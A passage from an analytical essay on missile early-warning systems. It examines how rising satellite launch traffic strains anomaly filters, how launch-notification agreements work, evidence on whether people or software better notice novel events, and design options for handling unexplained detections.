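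Russian crews have a harder job because they most need to judge American launches correctly. On October 10, 2026, a Falcon 9 carrying 21 communications satellites left Vandenberg, a military base in California. Four minutes later, a Minotaur rocket left the same base for Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, carrying a Mk 21 reentry vehicle, a type built to hold a nuclear warhead. Both flights were harmless, but a crew could not have known from the launch site alone which rocket was going into orbit. *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group*, a report by NV, suggests that Russia now has few satellites to check with. Russia may have lost much of the protection that the Soviet Union gained by adding a second viewpoint after the false alarm of 1983.

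Close pairs of launches are also becoming more common. If launches come at random times, the expected number of pairs in a year that are no more than 15 minutes apart is roughly

*n* × (*n* × 15 ÷ 525,600),

where *n* is the number of launches a year and 525,600 is the number of minutes. At 90 launches a year, a pair would occur about once every four years. At 329, there would be about three a year. On December 8, 2025, for example, a Chinese rocket left Taiyuan 15 minutes before a Falcon 9 left Florida. Larger clusters remain extremely unlikely, so McNamara's argument in 1967 that a mass attack could not pass for satellite launches still works.

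Early warning radars have a different problem, because they also track satellites and have to match what they detect with a catalog that held 35,163 objects in November 2026. New satellites can take days to appear in the public version. When a Chinese rocket released nine satellites on December 10, 2025, the US Space Force published their orbits within two days, which McDowell called notably fast. By then one of them had apparently passed dangerously close to a Starlink satellite. The military may have usable data before it publishes any, but ESA notes that some rocket bodies brake and re-enter before the tracking network has detected them repeatedly.

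Satellites that maneuver are also harder to match, because they may not be where their old orbits would put them. About 86% of the objects McDowell counts in the lower part of low orbit are active satellites that can maneuver.

These changes weaken some of the clues that might identify a fractional orbital weapon. One was its low orbit, about 160 km up for the Soviet weapon, but Falcon 9 rockets now routinely release Starlink satellites at about 250 km. The braking burn was a better clue, but many rocket stages now brake deliberately after delivering their satellites. ESA reports that this practice grew from 10% to over 65% in a decade, and that controlled re-entries of rocket bodies now outnumber uncontrolled ones.

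In the earlier example of an orbital weapon, an early burn raised the chance of an attack to about 9%, because only 1 in 1,000 peaceful flights braked before completing a revolution. If 1 in 50 did, the same burn would raise it to only about 0.5%. The real share of peaceful flights that brake this early is uncertain, since many stages probably complete at least one revolution first.

Failed launches can look similar. On December 22, 2025, a Japanese rocket's second stage lost pressure and left a navigation satellite in an orbit that dipped to 109 km. The rocket and satellite probably came down near Chile about two hours after launch.

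No public evidence shows that any of this has caused more false alarms. The yearly counts that Marsh obtained from NORAD end in 1983, and Hayes found no current equivalent. Space traffic can cause false alarms, as a falling rocket body did in one of the serious alerts of 1979. Warning computers and sensors have improved since then, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they have improved enough to handle the added traffic.

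### When an old filter meets new traffic

Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless launches. With 100 harmless launches a year, it produces one flag on average, and with 300 it produces three. The work of checking flags triples, but each harmless launch is no more likely to be flagged than before.

The flag rate need not stay the same. Suppose instead that the filter flags 1% of launches by familiar rockets on familiar routes and 20% of the others:

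| Launches a year | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | about 2 |
| 300, with growth in familiar rockets only | 295 | 5 | about 4 |
| 300, with many new rockets and routes | 240 | 60 | about 14 |

In the last row, launches have tripled but flags have risen about sevenfold. The real growth is somewhere between the last two rows. Falcon 9 launches are so frequent that any reasonable filter should recognize them, while new rockets and launch sites add unfamiliar cases.

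A filter trained only on rockets that discard their first stages might recognize a reusable rocket's climb but flag the burn its first stage makes on the way down. The new Zhuque-3 made such a burn in December 2025, before an explosion ended its landing attempt.

### Refitting the filter

Engineers can reduce the harmless flags by training the filter on recent launches, but they may also make it less sensitive to a new weapon. Suppose the filter uses one measurement of a rocket's flight, scaled so that the old traffic has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To flag 1% of old launches, it accepts readings between −2.58 and 2.58. New rockets and routes then double the standard deviation. A weapon's readings center on 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If the readings follow bell curves, the results are:

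| Filter | Accepted readings | Harmless flags in 300 launches | Chance of flagging the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old traffic | −2.58 to 2.58 | 59 | 92% |
| Refitted to new traffic | −5.15 to 5.15 | 3 | 12% |

The refitted filter works exactly as designed on harmless launches. It misses most of the weapons because their readings are no longer unusual.

The old filter raises 59 flags a year, or about one every six days, which may be tolerable if each flag only means that an officer takes a closer look.

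A single wide range also describes traffic from many different rockets poorly. Engineers could describe the normal flight of each type of rocket from each site separately, much as a tracking radar can use a separate gate for each motion model. The filter could then flag a reading that falls between two known groups. But this method needs data for every group, and a new type of rocket has none on its first flight. The filter would also accept a weapon launched on a familiar rocket, such as a Falcon 9, if it followed that rocket's usual path.

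Traffic can change faster than engineers update the filter. McDowell's list shows two launches for the Guowang network in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 17 by November 22, 2026. At the start of 2025, engineers who updated a filter once a year would have had few examples of launches that were about to become routine.

Engineers can also refit the filter too readily. If they treat every launch that was not followed by an attack as harmless, the training data will include any weapon tests they failed to recognize. China said its 2021 test was a spacecraft flight. If engineers had accepted that label, they would have trained the filter to treat such flights as normal.

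An attacker could exploit this by launching satellites along a weapon's intended route for a year or two before the attack. Egypt's repeated exercises had a similar effect on Israeli analysts in 1973. Nothing suggests that China's westward launches have this purpose, but they can affect a filter anyway. The October launch was the third in its series, and after enough such launches a regularly refitted filter would stop treating the direction as unusual.

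### More launches, more practice

Frequent launches may also make warning more reliable. Crews can now practice on nearly one space launch a day, and they soon learn whether their first judgment was right. Engineers can use the same launches to check sensors and train software. They can learn how much Falcon 9 flights normally vary from 165 attempts in a year, but could not learn this from only two flights.

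This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes about familiar rockets. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer mistakes about attacks, because all of the practice launches were harmless, and a crew could get a perfect record by judging every launch harmless.

Missile tests give crews some of the practice they otherwise lack. For October 2026, McDowell lists probable or confirmed tests by North Korea, France, the United States and Russia, as well as 21 launches to orbit. But the tests give crews practice only with missiles that have been tested in the open.

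The first flights of new rockets may be the most useful for that purpose. Engineers can record what their filter accepts before a new rocket flies, then check whether it flagged the launch or gave it the wrong label with high confidence. The three first flights in December 2025 could each have served as a small test. A filter that handled them well might still fail on a weapon, since none of those rockets was designed to look like something else.

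### Advance notice of launches

Governments can make harmless launches easier to recognize by announcing them. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The agreement does not cover ordinary satellite launches. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, the United States and Russia were still complying in 2026, so the agreement has outlasted New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired that February.

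The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is broader but looser. It has 145 member states, though China has never joined. Members promise to announce both missile and space launches and to describe their missile programs once a year. They post the notices on an online platform that Austria manages, according to nonproliferation.eu. The promise is political and not legally binding. The Code sets no clear deadline for a notice and does not firmly define which rockets it covers, so a member could send a late or vague notice without plainly breaking the rules.

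On August 11, 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called for stricter notification practice, with at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, including the class of missile, the time window and the direction of flight, according to Попов (2026), in *США и еще 40 стран потребовали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки*. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *США, Южная Корея, Япония и ещё 38 стран призвали предупреждать* that an unexpected Chinese missile launch had prompted the statement. One government objected that it was not bound by the practice or the Code, and criticized the American record on notification.

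Russia has become more secretive about its space program. RussianSpaceWeb reports that in 2026 Russia's space agency and defense ministry sharply cut what they publish about launches, sometimes omitting even the time of a completed launch. Russia also said it would stop giving the United Nations information about launches of defense satellites. Outsiders now have less information to check whether Russia still sends confidential notices before launches, though neither change proves that it has stopped.

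The value of a notice depends on how many governments send them. Suppose that governments announce 95% of peaceful launches and that an attacker would send a false notice half the time. An unannounced launch is then

0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10

times as likely if it is an attack as if it is peaceful. If governments announce only half of peaceful launches, the ratio falls to 1, and a missing notice is no evidence at all. At the 2025 launch rate, crews would also face about 165 unannounced peaceful launches a year instead of 16.

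Receiving a notice is weaker evidence. Even with 95% compliance, it only roughly halves the odds of an attack in this example, because an attacker may send a false notice. A crew can learn more by comparing the flight with the notice. If the rocket leaves at the wrong time or turns in the wrong direction, the crew has a specific reason to look again.

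## Do people recognize novelty better than automated detectors?

Designers of warning systems usually count on people to catch what the software misses. To recognize a new weapon, someone has to notice that an event is odd, judge whether the oddity is real or an artefact, and work out what the object is for. People often fail to notice the oddity. They have a better record at judging and explaining it, but have usually taken months to do so.

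No public experiment seems to compare radar or infrared operators with an anomaly detector on a new kind of target. There also seems to be no public test from 2025 or 2026 that gives people and multimodal AI models, which handle images as well as text, the same unfamiliar events and measures all three abilities. The best evidence comes from hospitals, baggage screening, astronomy and atmospheric science.

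### Gorillas in medical scans

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small growths). They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The 25 participants without medical training all missed it too.

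*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews this experiment and 13 other papers. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. In the largest gorilla study, 34 of 699 anesthesia staff (4.9%) reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray.

Radiologists also miss signs of disease, which are a better test than a gorilla because radiologists have a medical reason to look for them. In another experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

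Experience does not reliably help people notice the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. When medical staff watched a video of an operation, 38 of 46 students noticed the patient's head move, but only 13 of 31 anesthesiologists did. But in a simulated traffic stop, about a third of police officers missed a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees.

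One explanation is that experts learn what to ignore, and police officers have learned to look for guns. If so, an experienced warning crew might be good at spotting an odd missile but bad at spotting an attack that resembles the clutter they dismiss every day. This explanation is tentative because many of the groups were small, and Hults and colleagues found that few of the studies separated inattentional blindness from other causes of error.

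These experiments compared people with other people, so they do not show that software would have done better. A program trained only to find nodules would also miss a gorilla. An out-of-distribution detector might flag it, but probably along with many harmless scans.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they know what to look for. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched simulated baggage for weapons and tools. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from about 7% to 30%. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

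People can miss most of the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of this is a reasonable response to rarity, and well-designed software would do the same. Suppose that a detector gives each bag a score, and that the scores of safe and dangerous bags follow two bell curves whose centers are 3 standard deviations apart. If half the bags are dangerous, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is halfway between the centers, and the detector misses 7% of the dangerous bags. If only 1% are dangerous, the best threshold moves up by

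ln(99) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.53 standard deviations,

and the detector misses 51%. That is worse than the volunteers' 30%, but it makes fewer errors overall because it almost never stops a safe bag.

Software has an advantage here because engineers can choose the threshold. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they can leave the threshold halfway and accept false alarms on 7% of safe bags. A person's threshold is much harder to keep in place. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. The only method that raised detection was mixing in short periods with many targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also raised false alarms.

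*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a similar remedy. Volunteers searched for a rare letter among others, and adding practice trials with known targets and feedback reduced misses. But when there were two rare letters, practice helped most with the one that appeared more often in the practice trials. Drills that simulate attacks by known missiles might therefore do little to help a crew notice an unknown missile.

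Some misses come from haste, since people often catch the mistake when allowed to correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. Software doesn't have this problem, so it is better suited to watching for an event that may never happen.

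### Unfamiliar items in baggage

*Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 16 young adults searched X-ray images of bags for knives. Each person completed four sessions with one set of four knives and a fifth session with four knives of different shapes. Each session had 300 bags, 60 of them with a knife. The volunteers found 71% of the knives in the first session, 80% in the fourth, and 76% in the fifth, when the shapes changed. They wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe bags throughout.

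So the volunteers lost nearly half of what they had gained from practice when the knives' shape changed, but they still did well. Their overall score with the new knives, measured the same way as a detector's AUROC, was 0.96. That is higher than most detectors achieve on new classes of photographs, but the volunteers had an advantage because they knew they were looking for knives and that the new ones would look different. Their task was closer to covariate shift than to finding an unknown class.

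Another experiment suggests that people can learn to spot threats by studying harmless things. Psychologists in Britain taught 20 novices to recognize 14 categories of dangerous item in X-ray images, and another 20 to recognize 14 categories of safe item. When both groups then judged whether bags were dangerous, the group trained on safe items did better.

The researchers measured performance as *d′*, the distance between the centers of two bell curves like those above. On bags whose safe items were nearly all new to both groups, the group trained on safe items scored 1.34 and the other scored 0.81. If each group wrongly flagged 10% of safe bags, the first would catch 52% of the dangerous ones and the second 32%. This is encouraging for missile warning crews, who get far more practice with harmless launches than with attacks. But half of the test bags were dangerous, so the volunteers had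 good reason to be suspicious, and most people already know what a gun looks like.

### Distorted pictures

The most direct comparisons of people and machines use distorted photographs. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People were generally better than neural networks at recognizing objects through noise and other distortions. A network could beat people on a distortion it had trained on, but this advantage did not carry over to other distortions. For example, training on random black and white dots did not prepare a network for gray speckle.

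By 2021 the gap between people and networks had largely closed. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on up to a billion images and found that the best of them beat people on most of 17 sets of altered pictures. People might have done better if they had seen the pictures for longer. The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another but different ones from people, so a person and a network may catch more of each other's errors than two networks would.

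These results weaken the claim that people are better at seeing through haze or a dirty lens. They do not show whether people or automated detectors are better at noticing a new category, because every picture belonged to one of the 16 known categories.

### Green peas in Galaxy Zoo

The strongest example of people noticing a new class comes from Galaxy Zoo, a website where more than 200,000 volunteers sorted photographs of nearly a million galaxies by shape. Some noticed small, round, bright green objects and began collecting examples on the site's forum. *When Scientists Become Social Scientists* (2018) reports that the project's scientists had expected the volunteers only to classify. Twelve volunteers formed the "Peas Corps" and studied the underlying data, and professional astronomers then joined them.

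The objects turned out to be compact galaxies that form stars extremely fast. Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) examined 251 of them in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*. The survey's image software had classified 215 as stars, which seems to favor people over automated detectors.

The survey's software had already marked most of the peas for a closer look because their colors were outside the normal range for stars. Once the telescope had recorded their spectra, another program correctly identified all but four of them as galaxies. The software had therefore flagged individual objects as odd, but it was the volunteers who noticed that the objects belonged together and deserved an explanation. After that, a simple rule was enough to find more, and Cardamone and colleagues selected their 251 using five limits on color.

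The volunteers also had the advantage of numbers. Suppose that each viewer has a 4.9% chance of noticing something odd, the rate at which the anesthesia staff reported the gorilla. If three people look independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.951³ ≈ 14%.

With 40 people it is 87%. A warning crew is small, and its members share training and expectations, so they are likely to miss the same things.

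Volunteers didn't have to respond within minutes either. The forum let them return to an image, show it to others and look for more examples. The discovery of Hanny's Voorwerp, a vast glowing cloud near a galaxy, also began with a post there, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014).

Astronomers now often let software do the first search. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a neural network to rank nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble telescope's archive by how odd they looked, then inspected the highest-ranked ones themselves. They confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them previously undocumented. Two people could not have looked through the whole archive. The result does not show how many oddities the network ranked too low for anyone to inspect.

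### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above Halley, their Antarctic station. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light, since 1978. According to the popular story of the ozone hole, NASA missed the fall because its software deleted very low readings as errors.

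The program flagged the low readings and kept them. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the program calculated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. The profiles' totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU), the usual measure of ozone. The program could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cutoff at 180 DU. Farman, who had no reason to protect NASA, also said that the agency had not deleted the data.

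The accounts give this sequence:

- October 1983. Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops center to ask whether satellites confirmed readings of around 200 DU at Halley. Wallops did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed the question to Goddard, the center that did.
- June 1984. Goddard, which was about nine months behind, processed the October 1983 data. (Gavin dates this to August.) Much of the Antarctic data came out flagged.
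- October 1984. New readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite.
- November 1984. Shanklin wrote up the decline at Halley for his colleagues.
- December 1984. The NASA team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference the following August.
- May 1985. *Nature* published the British paper.

The participants disagree about how closely NASA was watching. Bhartia and McPeters say staff found the problem within hours of processing the data. Farman recalled that the program had flagged about 70% of one October's readings and that nobody was looking. The December summary shows that the NASA team believed its readings five months before the British paper appeared, but not how quickly the team noticed them.

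NASA spent most of the delay after June judging whether the readings were real. The team first suspected the satellite, which was years past its design life, but soon ruled out a fault. It then checked data from the South Pole station, which showed about 300 DU, roughly twice the satellite's values. The station was normally reliable, but its operators had made an error and later withdrew the readings. Halley's data would have helped, but the British had not sent them to the world ozone data center.

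The British team had doubts too. In an interview (Norton 1999, *Jon Shanklin*), Shanklin recalled that Farman at first discounted the October values because they depended on when the spring warming arrived. Shanklin was working through about ten years of unprocessed readings, so he compared recent Octobers directly with much older ones and found a steady decline. Two instruments side by side at Halley also gave the same results. According to the Independent, Farman ordered the newer one after a sharp dip in 1982, but Shanklin recalled that the purchase was largely planned anyway and that he took the instrument south in the 1981–82 season, before the October 1982 readings.

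The British published first mainly because they had a long, consistent record of ground measurements and sent it to a journal, while NASA had to wait for reliable ground data and then chose a conference eight months away. The British paper linked the hole to chlorine from industrial gases, but other scientists proposed rising air or the solar cycle as the cause. Aircraft measurements did not provide definitive evidence for chlorine until 1987.

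### When context helps and when it misleads

The usual argument for relying on people is that they have knowledge the detector lacks. Shanklin knew the mistakes observers commonly made when writing down readings, so he could remove those errors and trust the rest of the data. Petrov knew in 1983 that a real first strike would be much larger than the one the system reported.

Context also delayed the discovery of the ozone hole. According to The Independent, Farman doubted his instrument partly because NASA had reported nothing unusual from its satellites. But if NASA's backlog made it unlikely to report a real drop promptly, the lack of a report was weak evidence against one, like the fighter pilots' failure to find a small object at dusk in 2023.

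NASA's mistake in trusting the South Pole station was more defensible. Dual phenomenology requires checking against an independent instrument, and the station would have been right most of the time. At Opana and in the 1973 Concept, people also had accurate background knowledge but relied on it too much.

Context is therefore most useful when someone can check it. A crew can compare a launch with its advance notice, but it has no quick way to test a general belief that an enemy does not want war. A detector that uses only sensor data is neither misled nor helped by such beliefs. Multimodal AI models can take in notices, news and intelligence reports, so they could probably be misled in the same ways as people.

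### Watch crews and analysts

The successes in astronomy and atmospheric science came from people who could look at the data again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes search tasks, in which an image stays on the screen, from vigilance tasks, in which the signal is brief. An analyst's work is more like search, while a watch crew's is more like vigilance, though the crew's computers keep recordings.

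People are poor at spotting rare events during long watches, and a missile warning officer may never see a real attack in their career. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes an experiment in which people monitored simulated security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife. This is a trade publication's summary and does not give the number of participants, but the result fits the baggage experiments.

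For a watch crew, then, software is the better choice for noticing odd events, as long as someone looks at what it flags. Officers are more useful for judging whether an event is real, since they can question a sensor site or compare two sensors. They have little time to work out what an unfamiliar object is for, which took American analysts months with the Soviet orbital tests.

AI models might speed this up by suggesting explanations within seconds. But American officials had already thought of the right explanation in 1967. They needed evidence to choose it over the others, and much of that evidence came from watching more flights.

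## Ways to handle an event that fits no known class

If a warning system offers only "attack" and "no attack", officers have to guess about any event they cannot explain. Six designs would give them other options. Each would still miss some attacks, but not always the same ones, so a government could combine several.

The burden of handling these events depends on how many need attention. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That implies only about five real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the 6 to 20 missiles per shift that Hayes cites. The two sources may be counting different things, but Sodders's figures give a rough idea of the workload.

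### A status for unexplained events

The simplest design adds a third status, "unclassified but tracked" ("unclassified" meaning unidentified, not public). The software keeps tracking the event, and one named officer is responsible for it. When a time limit expires, that officer has to classify the event, pass it to someone more senior or justify an extension. American procedures for suspected attacks on satellites already have a similar status, called "concern".

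The time limit should depend on how soon the object could hit something. A five-minute limit is reasonable if the object could arrive in 25 minutes, but useless if it could arrive in three. The system must never delete the event when the limit expires, because the status would then only delay rejection.

At 6,500 events a month, officers handle about 217 a day. If 2% stay unexplained after a first look and each takes ten minutes, the new status adds about 43 minutes of work a day. At 20%, it adds about seven hours.

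No public test shows how well this works in missile warning, and a weapon that the software labels as a satellite launch with high confidence would never receive the new status. Hodge and colleagues recommend a similar approach for autonomous systems, in which designers decide in advance what happens after a monitor raises an alert and log every violation of the system's safety requirements.

### Directing another sensor at the event

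A warning system can also respond to an odd event by collecting more data. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, wanted software to do this automatically. If one sensor's data crossed a threshold, the software would direct another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look.

There is time for this during a 30-minute ballistic flight. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, write that American planners allow at least five minutes for launching missiles in response, which leaves 25 for everything else. The other times here are illustrative, in minutes after launch:

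- 1: An infrared satellite detects the exhaust.
- 2: The software finds no match. It asks a second satellite to look and tells the northern radars where to expect the object.
- 3: The second satellite also detects a hot, rising object, which makes reflected sunlight unlikely.
- 10: A radar detects the object.
- 12: The radar has a path and a predicted impact area.
- 25: The president's time to decide runs out.
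- 30: The missile lands.

The officers and the president have 13 minutes to use the radar's result. An orbital weapon coming from the south leaves far less time if nobody notices it until it rises above a radar's horizon. In minutes and seconds before impact:

- 3:00: A radar detects the object as it begins its braking burn.
- 2:30: The software finds no matching satellite in its catalog and requests infrared data.
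- 2:00: The burn ends. A satellite that scans every 10 seconds has had about three looks since the request.
- 1:30: The infrared result reaches an officer.
- 0:00: The warhead lands.

Ninety seconds might be enough to warn a base, but not to launch missiles. Infrared satellites should detect the launch of an orbital weapon, although an opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described a Chinese missile that could drop warheads from orbit "with virtually no warning". A weapon launched from Central Asia over the Antarctic would fly for more than an hour before reaching the United States, so the best time to request more data is just after launch. At the 2025 launch rate, tracking every rocket headed for orbit for its first 65 minutes would occupy sensors for about an hour a day. The United States would need enough sensors covering the Southern Hemisphere,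 and each would have less time for other targets.

A request should also state whether the second sensor has a clear view and what it ought to detect, so that officers know how much weight to give a blank result.

### Searching rejected data later

Storing rejected data lets analysts look for patterns that nobody noticed at the time. In 2015 a Florida mail carrier flew a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft, through protected airspace and landed on the lawn of the US Capitol, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021). No single monitoring system had identified it. NORAD later ran that day's data through Pathfinder, a machine-learning program that combines data from military, commercial and other government sensors. The program easily detected the gyrocopter, VanHerck said in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021).

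This shows that the discarded data contained useful information. It is weaker evidence that Pathfinder would have raised a useful alarm in 2015, because NORAD already knew about the flight and neither account gives the number of other unexplained tracks the program found.

Storing and searching the data also takes a lot of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one data feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day, or about 5,200 a second. A large search will find some patterns by chance. If software tests a million possible patterns and wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000, analysts receive 100 false discoveries. They can remove most of these by searching half of the data and checking the results against the other half.

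Someone also has to search promptly. NASA kept its low ozone readings but was about nine months behind in processing them. Like novel class discovery, even a prompt search works only if events recur, as weapon tests and the Chinese balloon flights did.

### A looser filter for analysts

Engineers can run two filters on the same live data. The strict one feeds the alarm chain, and the looser one sends its extra events only to analysts, who cannot raise an alarm.

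The Space Force has some of what this requires. Space Systems Command delivered new infrared processing software to both a missile warning squadron and an intelligence squadron's workstation at Buckley. No public source says that the intelligence squadron uses looser settings. In Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*, General Gregory Guillot explained that Pathfinder's algorithms can find valid tracks in data that radars set aside as clutter. But the military was using the algorithms to identify drone targets, so the results went to people who might act on them.

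The Space Force has also been developing a stricter filter for infrared data. Sodders reports that in a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, a machine-learning program could remove 80% of the false ones without losing a real one. If it removed the same share of the 6,500 monthly events, that would be about 5,200 events. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take an analyst nearly six hours a day.

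The study is encouraging, but it may have included few real tracks. If they were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 83. Losing none of 83 would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. All the real tracks also came from weapons that somebody had already identified.

Descriptions of the program also differ on what it does with doubtful tracks. Sodders wrote that it would reduce the false events shown to operators. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the developer, told C4ISRNET that the program would still show doubtful tracks and let a person decide. Only the design Stengel described protects against discarding the track of a new weapon.

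A second filter helps only if it receives the data that the first one discards. VanHerck said in July 2021 that Pathfinder could assess all the data from the northern radar chain, up from about 2%. NORAD still had to loosen its velocity gates after the balloon arrived 18 months later. The gates may have removed slow objects before the data reached Pathfinder, or perhaps nobody was looking for balloons.

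Keeping analysts out of the alarm chain prevents the looser filter from causing false alarms, but it leaves an analyst who recognizes a real attack with no quick way to report it. Analysts could instead be allowed to request data from another sensor, and any alarm would still depend on what that sensor detects.

### Testing on simulated weapons

Engineers can simulate weapons that intelligence agencies consider possible and check whether a filter rejects them. Falcone and colleagues expect warning software to depend heavily on simulations, because real launches are too rare to supply enough training data. They warn that wrong intelligence would bias the software and that a program trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

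The best test of a filter uses weapons its engineers have not seen. One team could invent 20 designs, give the engineers ten for training and keep ten for the test. Training on the first ten would be a form of outlier exposure, so the engineers would also have to check that the filter still recognizes known missiles in poor conditions. Even if the filter caught all ten test designs, its true miss rate on similar designs could be as high as 26%, and its miss rate on weapons the team had not imagined would remain unknown.

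Sodders describes a more realistic test using Project Paladin, a runner-up in the competition that funded the infrared filter. This spacecraft is designed to recreate various scenarios for real sensors on the ground and in space, so it would test the sensors as well as the software. But simulated attack data caused a NORAD false alarm in 1979, so operators would need a reliable way to identify the test.

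### Precautions and irreversible steps

Different responses can have different thresholds. Under the cost rule for alarms, a step makes sense if the chance of an attack exceeds

harm if there is no attack ÷ (harm if there is no attack + harm it prevents in an attack).

With invented figures, the thresholds are:

| Step | Harm if no attack | Harm prevented in an attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
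| Hold a telephone conference | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Start bomber engines | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Send bombers into the air | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Launch missiles | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

In the earlier base-rate example, an unexplained event confirmed by a radar had about a 1 in 120 chance of being an attack. Officers could start the bombers' engines without deciding what the object was.

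The United States already works partly this way, holding conferences of more senior officials as evidence accumulates. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) notes that commanders can recall bombers but cannot disable land-based missiles after launch.

Falcone and colleagues would go further with a policy they call *decide under attack*, which a retired admiral, James Winnefeld, first proposed. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false, which would relieve the pressure to launch within minutes. But the missiles would still launch unless someone canceled the order, so the policy is riskier than an ordinary precaution. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel the strike.

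Low thresholds have other risks. An adversary may detect bombers taking off and think an attack is coming, and frequent precautions can wear out crews.

### Machine learning in American and Chinese warning

American officials are adding machine learning to early warning but say people will keep control of nuclear decisions. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while remaining subordinate to people. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to use AI at the most critical decision points.

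The equipment that feeds those decisions already uses machine learning. On September 23, 2025, the warning squadron at Buckley formally accepted the new infrared processing software, according to Space Operations Command. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says it uses AI "throughout the stack" and can detect fainter threats sooner. Greater sensitivity tends to produce more false tracks, as Stengel pointed out, so it increases the need for filters.

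In 2026 Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, listed orbital bombardment systems and hypersonic gliders among the main threats. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that such weapons increase the need for integrated warning and shared data. Integration could help officers track a weapon as it passes from one sensor's coverage to the next, but it does not by itself give the software a description of a weapon nobody has seen.

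China is building a system to detect an attack and retaliate before the warheads land. Gebara (2026), in testimony to Congress, called this a policy shift toward launch on warning. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, relies mainly on Chinese military textbooks and technical papers. Some of the papers propose using machine learning to combine measurements from several sensors into one judgment about a missile. Some Chinese analysts also hope AI can separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

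Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks dual phenomenology, although it has the satellites and radars for it. Their worry is reasonable but not firmly established, because research papers show what engineers are studying rather than what officers must do before reporting an attack. The two analysts concede that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

### Does fusion hide disagreement between sensors?

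*Fusion* combines data from several sensors into one assessment. It can reveal an object that no single sensor identifies, such as the gyrocopter, but it can also hide a disagreement that would have been a clue to a new weapon.

Suppose that each sensor reports how many times more likely its data are if there is a missile than if there is not. If the sensors' errors are independent, the software multiplies the two numbers:

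| Situation | Satellite | Radar | Fused result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects a launch, radar finds nothing | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Neither sensor has useful data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

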